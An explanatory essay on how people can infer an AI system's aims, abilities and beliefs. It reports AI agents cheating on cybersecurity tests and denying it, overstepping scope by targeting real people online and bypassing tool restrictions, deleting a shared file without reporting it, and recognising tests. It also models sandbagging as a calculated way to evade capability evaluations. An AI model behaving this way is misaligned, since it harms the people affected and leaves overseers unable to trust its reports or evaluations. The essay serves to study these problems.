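GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the researchers had it answer without any written reasoning, so its choices are weak evidence about current systems. The finding about people may hold for longer, because it concerns what they assume when they know little. The harm this assumption does depends on the model. If a newer one cooperated 55 per cent of the time, the same guesses would be nearly right. In a theoretical model, He and colleagues also show that people who project delegate too much.

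### Asking it

A user would learn nothing by asking the AI in the accept-or-check game whether it is careful or opportunistic. A careful system would say it is careful, and an opportunistic one would gain by saying the same. The answer is not a signal in Spence's sense, because giving it takes no effort, whether it is true or false.

*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it when asked. AISI counts it as cheating when a model goes outside the scope of the task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. No prompt specifically told the models to cheat. To detect cheating, AISI used a language model that read the full record of each run, including the reasoning and every action. This monitor may miss some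 cases, so AISI treats the measured cheating rates as lower bounds.

AISI could check the models' answers against the records, but a user who sees only the finished work cannot. A model that denies cheating isn't necessarily hiding anything, since it may not classify what it did as cheating. An admission isn't reliable either, as Summer Yue found when her agent claimed to remember an instruction it had apparently lost.

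Questions with checkable answers are more useful. Before an agent starts work, its user can ask which files it plans to delete and later compare the list with what it deleted. She learns little about its aims from the list alone, but a mismatch would be a clear warning.

### Reading what the developer published

Anthropic publishes what it calls a constitution for Claude, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec. These documents cover, for example, what a model should do when a user's request conflicts with the instructions of the company that deployed it. They show which behaviour the developer would regard as a fault and probably try to correct. They also settle some questions that observing the model would not, such as whether the developer intended a refusal or it was an accident of training. However, they do not show how closely the trained model matches what the developer intended.

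Models do not reliably follow even explicit instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity puzzles under three sets of instructions. The first did not mention cheating, the second told the models to solve the puzzles legitimately and not search online for solutions, and the strictest listed prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Kouremetis audited each of the 1,518 runs. The instructions against cheating cut the overall rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but eight models still passed some puzzles by cheating under the strictest version, and four cheated more with instructions against it than without. The remaining cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure. Someone who knew only the instructions would have predicted the overall fall in cheating but not the rise in four of the models.

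### Watching what it chooses

Economists usually infer what people want from what they choose. GPT-4o's choices in the experiment by He and colleagues show how this can fail. GPT-4o gave away 64 of its 100 tokens when a stranger received two tokens for every one it gave up. The prisoner's dilemma offers the same rate of exchange, because a player who cooperates gives up 10 tokens and the other player gains 20, whatever the other does. Yet GPT-4o cooperated only a tenth of the time. An observer who had seen only the giving problem would have called the model generous and wrongly predicted that it would cooperate.

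Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate what an observer can establish about an AI's choices in a new setting from its choices in a familiar one. They begin by assuming, in the observer's favour, that the AI correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the familiar setting, a condition they call grounding. They also assume that the AI always takes the action with the highest expected utility according to its own picture of the world, and that the observer knows what that utility is and has enough data to know how often each action leads to each result.

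In their example, an AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, and gets utility when patients recover. The example's numbers imply that 40 per cent of patients have healthy blood pressure, and that among them A cures everyone and B cures half. Among the rest, each treatment cures a third. The AI therefore chooses A. Now suppose all its patients also take another drug that gives them healthy blood pressure. Will the AI still choose A?

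Nothing changes for the 40 per cent whose blood pressure was already healthy. Their recovery rate is 50 percentage points higher with A than with B, which contributes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to A's advantage over all patients. Nobody has seen how the other 60 per cent respond to either treatment once their blood pressure is healthy. The AI may expect A to cure all of them and B none, or the reverse, and either belief is consistent with everything it has done. Its estimate of A's overall advantage could therefore be anywhere from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. Since part of this range is below zero, the observer cannot rule out that the AI will switch to B.

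More generally, suppose that a share *s* of past cases resembled the new setting, and that A did better by *a* in those cases. The observer can be certain that the AI will choose A only if *s* × *a* > 1 − *s*. With *a* = 0.5, more than two thirds of the patients would need to have had healthy blood pressure from the start. Observing the AI in several different settings narrows the range of possibilities. But if the AI learns that conditions have changed and nobody specifies how, Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer cannot use its past behaviour to rule out any choice.

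All this assumes that the observer knows the AI's aims. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that has learned a substitute for recovery, such as its own notion of an improving patient. If at least 90 per cent of actual recoveries count as successes under the substitute, the lower bound on A's advantage falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If nothing connects the substitute with recovery, the bound falls to −1, the lowest possible value, and the AI's past choices don't help predict its behaviour.

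The bounds are worst cases because they allow for every picture of the world that fits the data, including many that a doctor would dismiss as far-fetched. A forecaster who accepts being wrong occasionally can do much better, especially if the new setting is like the old one. *The perilous state of frontier AI* cites a June 2026 study in which OpenAI predicted a model's behaviour before release by simulating its deployment, using about 1.3 million conversations. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, which is good enough for many decisions. However, the method could not estimate rates below about 1 in 200,000 messages, and a behaviour at that rate would still occur five times a day in a service that handles a million messages a day.

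### Testing it with temptations

Waiting for rare misbehaviour to appear is slow and can be harmful, so testers set up situations in which the system would gain from misbehaving. The safety startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that the testers repeated each variant five times.

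Across 20 models, cheating rates range from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Someone who knew Astra well and expected Flash to behave the same way would underestimate its rate by a factor of nearly 80. Knowing the developer helps somewhat, since OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. But Google's models differ widely from one another. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs, while Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released less than a week earlier, cheated in 18.6 per cent. Experience with one model is therefore a poor basis for predicting how another will behave, even when both come from the same company.

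Testers can measure how often an AI system cheats without learning why it does. In one scenario that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, a store of files that programmers reuse. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Its training may have left it indifferent to the other team, or it may have misjudged whether anyone needed the file. A tester could separate these explanations by stating explicitly in the instructions that the other team was using the file. If the agent still deleted it, misjudgement would be a less likely explanation.

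Kouremetis's experiment suggests that the rates also depend on how the testers worded the tasks. Training can distort the rates too. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that when companies report results on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game the benchmarks. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, though a developer could still train on similar ones.

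### When a system recognises the test

Good behaviour in a test is evidence of good aims only if a system with bad aims would probably have behaved worse. Kovařík and colleagues describe the extreme case, a strategic assistant that can recognise every test, so that passing is no evidence of its aims. The evidence is also weaker when a system can recognise only some tests.

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a system is misaligned, with aims that conflict with its developer's, and that a misaligned system cheats in half the scenarios where it has the chance. If it never recognised a test, the chance that it was misaligned after completing 20 scenarios without cheating would be about one in a million. But if a misaligned system has a 10 per cent chance of recognising the whole series as a test and behaving well throughout, it passes about a tenth of the time. The chance that a system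 which passed is misaligned is then 0.1/1.1, or about 9 per cent. More scenarios of the same kind would not reduce this figure, because the system would recognise them by the same clues, so adding a different kind of scenario is worth more than adding another hundred of the same kind. More scenarios do help if the system recognises some of them and misses others.

UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it pressed a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved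 better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models' awareness of being evaluated.

Both explanations fit the test results. If training improved the models' aims, they should also behave better when nobody is testing them, but if they only became better at recognising tests, their behaviour in real use may not have changed. One way to find out which is right is to remove the clues that give a test away and see whether the improvement remains.

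Recognizing a test can also make a system look worse than it is. A model that believes nothing around it is real may do things that it would not do to a real person. This may partly explain why the Claude models attacked systems that they had been told were simulated. A tester who does not know what the system believes about its situation may think it better or worse than it is.

### Looking inside

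Anyone with access to a model's parameters can look for its aims in its internal activity as well as its behaviour. One method resembles the search for new chess ideas in AlphaZero, except that researchers look for a direction in the model's activations that separates honest work from cheating. They can then monitor that direction in new cases, or suppress it and see whether the behaviour changes. They can do the same with the pattern that appears when a model recognises a test. If the model starts to misbehave once they suppress that pattern, its earlier good behaviour was poor evidence of its aims.

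In principle, such methods can get past the limits that Bellot and colleagues proved, because those limits apply to an observer who sees only behaviour. In the medical example, it would be enough to know what the AI's picture of the world implies about patients who take the second drug. Bellot and colleagues think their results support efforts to work out what pictures of the world AI systems have learned.

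Researchers need examples whose correct labels they already know, and the pattern they find may track something that merely accompanies cheating, such as the presence of a scoring program. The pattern can then fail in a new setting, just as a prediction from behaviour can. Finding no sign of a bad aim is also weak evidence that the system has none, since nobody has a complete list of what to look for. Customers of a closed model cannot use these methods.

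### What outsiders have been able to establish

People without access to a model's internals or test records depend on the developer's account, or on someone who has checked it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has done such checks at Anthropic. Preparing to share records can also reveal problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search for break-ins by Claude covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which Claude also had internet access. The company noticed the omission while assembling transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident in the missing set.

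Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. The argument draws on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, a review of how the company trained the current models, and tests of those models. The limitations listed in the report include the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

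Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their review was relatively lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the company's checks. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

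More access helps evaluators, but it doesn't remove all their uncertainty. METR's evaluators saw a good deal of confidential material for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so readers cannot check the reasoning. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers remained uncertain. Cotra attributes such difficulties to the lack of settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control.

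Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They concluded much less about the models' aims than about what the models could do. If capabilities grow and nobody learns more about those aims, the main reason for thinking the risk is low will disappear.

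## Finding out what an AI system is able to do

METR's reviewers judged the system's risk largely by what it could not do. This approach requires a good understanding of what a system can do, and nobody has a complete list of a language model's abilities. Developers train a model for general skill with text and code, then discover many of its abilities by trying it out.

A list of an AI system's tools doesn't show everything the system can do. An agent with a browser can do whatever any website lets a visitor do, including things its user has never heard of. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that new tools or instructions can change what a system can accomplish, so a test of one configuration may not cover another. Updates also add abilities. Dreyfuss and Raux tested ChatGPT on school mathematics in August 2023 for *Human Learning about AI* (2025), and had to leave out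 problems with charts and drawings because ChatGPT could not yet process images.

An AI system's abilities are also uneven by human standards. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes AI failures as local and opaque, meaning that they are concentrated in certain areas and users can't tell in advance which ones. It cites a 2023 field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some tasks but made their work worse on others that looked similar. People's abilities are uneven too, but we know roughly which ones go together. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that this knowledge misleads us about AI, because AI performance comes from different processes than human performance does.

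### Judging an AI by what people find hard

Dreyfuss and Raux measured how much people rely on a problem's difficulty for humans when they predict whether an AI will solve it. They used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school test and defined a problem's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82 per cent of the problems, against 67 per cent for the average person. It failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, so human difficulty did not help predict its mistakes.

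The researchers then paid 911 people for accurate predictions of ChatGPT's answers, and another 222 for predictions of a randomly chosen person's answers. On average, people gave ChatGPT an 80 per cent chance of answering correctly, which was almost exactly right. But they gave it a chance of about 90 per cent on the easiest problems and 65 per cent on the hardest. Anyone who checked only the average would have concluded that people understood ChatGPT's ability well.

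As difficulty rose, predictions about ChatGPT fell only half as steeply as predictions about people. This may be because participants pictured ChatGPT as a person who is very good at maths, rather than because they only half believed in the comparison with people. The tenth of participants who were most optimistic about people gave nearly the same pattern of answers as those judging ChatGPT.

Dreyfuss and Raux explain the results with a model that suits students well, in which each student has a single level of ability and each problem a single level of difficulty. Suppose a strong student solves 95 per cent of easy problems and 60 per cent of hard ones, while a weak student solves 80 and 20 per cent. Solving a hard problem triples the odds that a student is strong, while solving an easy one multiplies them by only 1.2. Failing an easy problem divides the odds by four, and failing a hard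 one only halves them.

Participants reasoned about ChatGPT in the same way. According to the estimates, seeing it solve a very hard problem raised their prediction of its performance on another problem by about 13 percentage points more than seeing it solve a very easy one. Seeing it fail an easy problem lowered the prediction by about 5 points more than seeing it fail a hard one. These inferences were mistaken for ChatGPT 3.5, because the problems it failed were unrelated to how difficult people found them.

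### Whether experience corrects the mistake

In another experiment, 117 participants each made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a person or to an AI, and learned after each decision whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78 per cent of the half of the problems that were easy for them and 23 per cent of the hard half, while the AI solved 66 per cent of each. The best plan was therefore to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI.

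At the end, each participant chose who would do 10 more problems of each kind. When the AI had a name and typed its answers like a person, 34 per cent of participants gave it all the problems and 55 per cent chose the best plan. When the researchers presented the same AI as a "black box", 15 per cent gave it all the problems and 73 per cent chose the best plan.

In the researchers' theory, a person who judges AI on a single scale of ability never settles on the best plan, because they assume that an AI that beats people at hard problems must also beat them at easy ones. More than half the participants settled on the best plan, so most people do not hold this belief so rigidly. The others may not all have been projecting, because participants saw only the result of the option they picked. If someone tried each option 15 times on the easy problems, luck alone would typically shift the 12-point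 gap by 16 points. Using the AI for everything was also only slightly worse than the best plan, with about 13.2 of the 20 final problems solved instead of 14.4. The comparison between the two presentations is stronger evidence, because luck and the small difference in scores affected both groups.

Dreyfuss and Raux also found the effect among parents shown answers from a real parenting-advice chatbot. All the parents saw useless answers, but some saw mistakes that a person might make and others saw stranger ones. If someone asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install it is a more human mistake than advice on baby food. Of the parents who saw the stranger mistakes, 39 per cent asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49 per cent of those who saw the more human ones. Most of the chatbot's answers were very useful, so some parents rejected a good service because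 its occasional failures looked absurd.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that strange errors, such as failures on easy tasks, put people off in general more than failures on hard ones. In the experiment, 577 Americans saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five attempts failed, either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids fell from 27 to 21 cents as the number of errors rose from one to five. But people who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, compared with 25 for those who had seen errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

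The two findings may be compatible. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants updated their predictions after a single result, so they had to guess the pattern behind it. In the diagram experiment, people saw ten results arranged by difficulty and could see where the tool failed. Anthis and colleagues suggest that an AI need not resemble us if its limits are clear, as with a calculator, which nobody expects to hold a conversation. But even in their experiment, errors on easy tasks lowered people's stated expectations of AI in general.

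People may also overrate AI most on easy tasks. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compares the time and effort that people predict for 24 simple tasks with what the tasks take, and reports that people overestimate how much AI helps. This finding is about time saved rather than accuracy, but the error is in the same direction as the overconfidence about ChatGPT on easy problems.

### When a better model leads to more mistakes

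People also have to decide which questions to give an AI, and a more capable model can make that decision harder. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) illustrates this with two imaginary models. One can do only arithmetic. The other can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user who recognises the first model's limits asks it only for arithmetic and gets no wrong answers. When she sees the second model handle multivariable calculus, she trusts it with everything. If she asks it equal numbers of questions about arithmetic and the two kinds of calculus, a third of its answers are wrong, although it is at least as good as the first model on every question.

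She also gets calculus answers that the simpler model could not have given her, so whether she is worse off depends on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to her and a wrong one is worth −*α*. If she thinks the model has a chance *b* of being right, she should use it when *b* ≥ *α*(1 − *b*), or *b* ≥ *α*/(1 + *α*). She needs to be at least 50 per cent confident if a mistake does as much harm as a right answer does good, and at least 99 per cent confident if it does 99 times as much.

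Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 examples of how people generalise, using questions from 79 tasks in standard AI tests. Participants estimated the chance that a language model would answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they kept their original estimate. They were more likely to revise it after seeing a wrong answer than a right one.

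The researchers then used a statistical model of these beliefs to score eight language models, all now out of date. A model scored higher if people were confident about the questions it got right and doubtful about those it got wrong, and *α* set the weight on the wrong ones. GPT-4 had the best score at the 50 per cent threshold (0.569 out of 1) and the worst at the 99 per cent threshold (0.379).

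The reversal is small, because the best score at the 99 per cent threshold was only 0.392. Such small differences, estimated from 500 sampled pairs of questions, are weak evidence that larger models mislead people more. The level of the scores is more striking. At that threshold they depend almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, and they imply that people gave all eight models roughly a 60 per cent chance of answering those questions correctly. That is well below the 99 per cent a cautious user would require, but it would often be enough for someone with less to lose.

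### Wrong beliefs about ability in training

A mistaken belief about an AI's ability can also change the AI through training. Much reward training uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare two examples of behaviour and say which is better. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that these raters judge partly by what they think the system can do. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. A rater who thinks the car drives perfectly prefers the cliff road. If the car learns to take that road but still steers imperfectly, it may go over the edge.

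In a simpler version, the safe option gives 0, and the risky option leads to a further choice where the right move gives 10 and the wrong move gives −10. If the trained system will make the wrong move with probability *p*, the risky option is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 10 − 20*p* on average, so the rater should prefer it only when *p* is below one half. Suppose *p* is 0.6. A rater who expects perfect play thinks the risky option is worth 10 and trains the system to take it, although it is worth −2. If *p* is 0.1, a rater who underestimates the system and trains it to take the safe option gives up an average of 8.

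Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on this damage for a simple case, in which the rater misjudges the value of one action in one situation by *δ*. The trained system's total reward then falls short of the best that training could have achieved by at most *δ*/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* is the discount factor, a number below 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With *γ* = 0.9, the limit is ten times the error. The proof assumes that raters never contradict themselves and that the system follows every preference exactly, so it does not give a figure for a real language model. But the researchers also found in a study that changing human raters' beliefs about an agent's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred.

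Raters who overestimate an agent could teach it to attempt things it can't do safely. A user who later sees the agent take such a risk might conclude that it doesn't care about harm, when the cause was that its raters had overestimated its skill.

### Actions that nobody had listed

In these studies, people misjudged how well the AI would do a particular task they had in mind. A record of successes and failures can correct that mistake, but it can't reveal an action people haven't thought of, because they won't have recorded any results for it. Standard game theory has trouble representing this kind of unawareness.

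Professional testers also overlook actions. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, examines the tests in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope. It covers all 122 runs of those tests, across seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI found no resulting harm, though in several cases only an alert person prevented it.

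The testers had left internet access on so that the agents could download tools. They did not anticipate that agents would use it to target real people, and they had not told the agents not to because the instruction had not seemed clearly necessary. One agent left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents used what it had left behind. AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models became more capable.

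The figure of 10 runs in 122 is a poor estimate of how often agents would do such things elsewhere. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, the developers' usual safeguards against cyber misuse were off, and in some runs faulty instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. The other five models did nothing of the kind in 44 runs, but even if all five behaved alike and the runs were independent, that result would be compatible with a rate of about 1 run in 15.

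Less serious cases have turned up in ordinary work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around restrictions on data and on one of its own tools, and exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. Although these actions were unintended, Anthropic may have foreseen some of them and judged them unlikely. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. This blocks both known and unforeseen actions on live websites, but it makes the tests less like real use.

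An AI's actions are hard to list even after it has taken them. After its first search for break-ins by Claude missed one, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is useful evidence about break-ins, but a search can only find the kinds of behavior its designers specified.

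Forecasters who can't name the actions they have missed can still estimate how often new kinds will appear. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good worked out a rule for this, which ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. The chance that the next observation is of a new kind is roughly the share of observations so far whose kind has appeared only once. If a company has logged 1,000 cases of its agents overstepping, and 50 were the only one of their kind, the next case has about a 5 per cent chance of being a new kind. The rule assumes that conditions stay the same, so a new model or tool makes the estimate unreliable, which is one argument for widening an agent's permissions in stages.

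### When a system gains by hiding its ability

An AI system might also make its action space look smaller than it is, which researchers call sandbagging. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models sandbagging as a game, as part of a broader argument that people cannot rely on AI continuing to need them. In the game, whether a system is highly capable is independent of whether it is misaligned. A highly capable system can show its ability in an evaluation or hide it at some loss to itself. The evaluation detects the hiding with some probability, and people then decide whether to halt the system or let it continue.

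Suppose a capable system is worth 10 to people if it is aligned and −40 if it is misaligned, and 30 per cent of systems are misaligned. A capable system is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5 on average, so people halt every system they know to be capable. They let a system that appears weak continue if capable systems are not too common.

A capable system that shows its ability therefore gets nothing. If it hides its ability, it loses *c* and continues with probability 1 − *d*, where *d* is the detection rate. If continuing is worth *V* to the system, it gains from hiding when (1 − *d*)*V* > *c*. With *V* = 10 and *c* = 2, an evaluation that catches half of all attempts leaves an expected gain of 5 − 2 = 3. Hiding stops being worthwhile when the detection rate reaches 80 per cent.

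This reasoning also applies to aligned systems. An aligned system loses everything if people halt it, and it may have more to lose than a misaligned one because it values the good it would do. If it counts people's gain of 10 as its own, continuing is worth 20 to it, and the chance of detection must reach 90 per cent to deter it from hiding. Below 80 per cent, both kinds hide, so 30 per cent of the systems caught hiding are misaligned, the same share as before the test. Between 80 and 90 per cent, these payoffs imply that only aligned systems would hide, so hiding would be a sign of good aims.

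This conclusion depends on what "aligned" means. In Mohseni's model, an aligned system cares about people's welfare but has no particular objection to deceiving them. Developers also try to train systems to be honest and to accept being shut down. If that training raised an aligned system's penalty for hiding from 2 to 15, it would stop hiding once the chance of detection reached 25 per cent, while a misaligned system would continue up to 80 per cent. Over most of that range, hiding would be strong evidence of misalignment.

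The model also has no extra penalty for being caught, since people treat a detected hider like any other capable system. Suppose detection reduced the system's payoff by a further 10, for example because its developer retired it permanently instead of pausing it. A misaligned system would then hide only if 10(1 − *d*) − 10*d* > 2, so 40 per cent detection would be enough to deter it. People also do not usually halt a system because it is capable. Developers sell capability, so most systems probably benefit from showing what they can do. A system more plausibly has an incentive to hide particular abilities that would lead to restrictions, such as skill at breaking into computers.

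A system must also understand all this to act on it. Mohseni cites research in which models deliberately underperformed on capability tests. The researchers had made them do it, so this shows that models can hide their abilities, not that they choose to. Testers could look for hiding by also setting the same tasks where a high score carries no risk of restrictions and comparing the results, though a system that suspected the purpose might hide its abilities in both settings.

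Mohseni recommends against basing decisions to halt AI on capability alone, because such a rule gives every capable system a reason to conceal what it can do. In the example, people halt capable systems only because too many are misaligned. If fewer than 20 per cent were misaligned, a capable system would be worth having on average, so people would let it continue, and neither aligned nor misaligned systems would gain by hiding their capability. Better evidence about a system's aims could therefore make it easier to find out what the system can do.

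## Finding out what an AI system believes and how it reasons

Someone who knows an AI system's aims and abilities can still predict its behavior badly if she doesn't know what it believes. Suppose a system writes her a market report forecasting that a competitor will close down. She may want to know whether the system really believes this, how sure it is, and how it reached that conclusion. She can't always infer one answer from another, since a system may be right but unsure, or sure for a reason its text doesn't mention.

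In practice, an AI system believes a claim to the extent that it answers and acts as if the claim were true in many different situations. A language model has no list of beliefs or aims to look up, but a tester can ask the same question in different words, or ask about something that follows from the answer. If the system forecasts that a competitor will close in March but expects the competitor's new product to be on sale in June, it has no settled belief about whether the competitor will close.

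Actions are also evidence of what an AI system believes, but they depend on its aims too, so the fact that the agent deleted another team's file did not show what it believed about the file. Statements and actions can also conflict, as when Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and attacked anyway.

### How sure it is and how sure it sounds

A language model generates text by giving each possible next fragment a probability. On a multiple-choice question, the probability it gives its chosen letter can measure its confidence. Users normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how much of the model's confidence the text conveys. They showed 301 people in the United States questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right.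 The models they used (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o) are now old.

The models' confidence and the readers' can be compared by how often a randomly chosen right answer was given higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The models' own probabilities scored 75 to 78 per cent, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 59 to 60 per cent. Most of the information in the models' probabilities about which answers were wrong therefore didn't reach the readers.

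On multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right. This may be partly because the researchers picked questions to cover the full range of model confidence, and on these GPT-3.5 was right only 55 per cent of the time and PaLM2 only 50 per cent. People who expected the models to do as well as usual would have been too optimistic. But that expectation would have raised all their estimates alike, so it cannot explain why they had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

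In a further experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied how sure the explanation sounded and how long it was. People trusted an answer less if it began with "I am not sure" and more if the explanation was longer, although length did not help them judge whether the answer was right. With long explanations they ranked a right answer above a wrong one 54 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent when they saw only the answer and a statement of confidence. The evidence favoured no real difference between the two rates.

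When the wording happened to match the model's confidence, people's estimates were more accurate and distinguished better between right and wrong answers. However, their own answers to the questions did not improve, probably because few participants knew the subjects well enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they overruled the model, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model had been right on 39 per cent of the same questions.

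### How often it guesses

An AI system that doesn't know an answer can say so or guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, uses to measure whether models guess. The original version had 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law and health. Models answer without web access or other tools, with instructions to answer only if they are confident. Another model grades the answers.

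The guessing rate, which Artificial Analysis calls the "hallucination rate", is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partly right answers and questions the model declined. It excludes fully correct answers, so a rate of 59 per cent does not mean that 59 per cent of a model's answers are wrong.

That was the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. The company also publishes a net score, the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. Readers can estimate how often three of the models are wrong from this score and the accuracy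 figures in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* and the October announcement.

| Model | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Guessing rate | Wrong, of answers that were right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 13% |

Fable is more likely than Opus to guess when it doesn't know the answer, but a smaller share of its answers is wrong because it knows more. The guessing rate is the figure to use when choosing a model for questions near the limit of its knowledge. Once a user has an answer, the last column is closer to what she needs, though her questions are probably easier than the ones tested here.

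A high guessing rate also doesn't prove that a model misjudges its own knowledge. The net score gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. With a chance *x* of being right, the expected score for answering is *x* − (1 − *x*) = 2*x* − 1, so answering is better than declining whenever *x* is above one half. Suppose a system is certain of 45 answers out of 100, 60 per cent sure of another 40, and has no idea about the remaining 15. It answers 85 questions, gets 16 wrong and declines 15. Its guessing rate is 16/31, or 52 per cent, even though its confidence was accurate on every question. But the user may not be able to tell the certain answers from the 60 per cent ones. Jackson and colleagues note that most benchmarks don't penalise wrong answers, which rewards guessing however unsure the model is.

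Guessing rates can change abruptly from one model version to the next. On the older edition of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a fall from 92 to 51 per cent with the release of GPT-6 Astra. On the current edition, the rate rose from 50 per cent for GPT-6 Astra to 59 per cent for its successor. Companies' own figures may use different definitions. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2 per cent in its launch post, then changed it to 2 per cent within about three hours. Both figures are too far below the benchmark's rate of about 50 per cent to be measures of the same thing.

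### Whether the written reasoning is the real reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Suppose a user asks an AI system whether a competitor will close, and mentions that she is 60 per cent sure it will. The system agrees and cites falling sales, but it could have written the same reasoning whether or not her comment influenced its answer. If it ignored her comment and would be right 80 per cent of the time without it, its agreement should raise her confidence to 86 per cent. If it adopted her view and then looked for support, she should still be 60 per cent sure.

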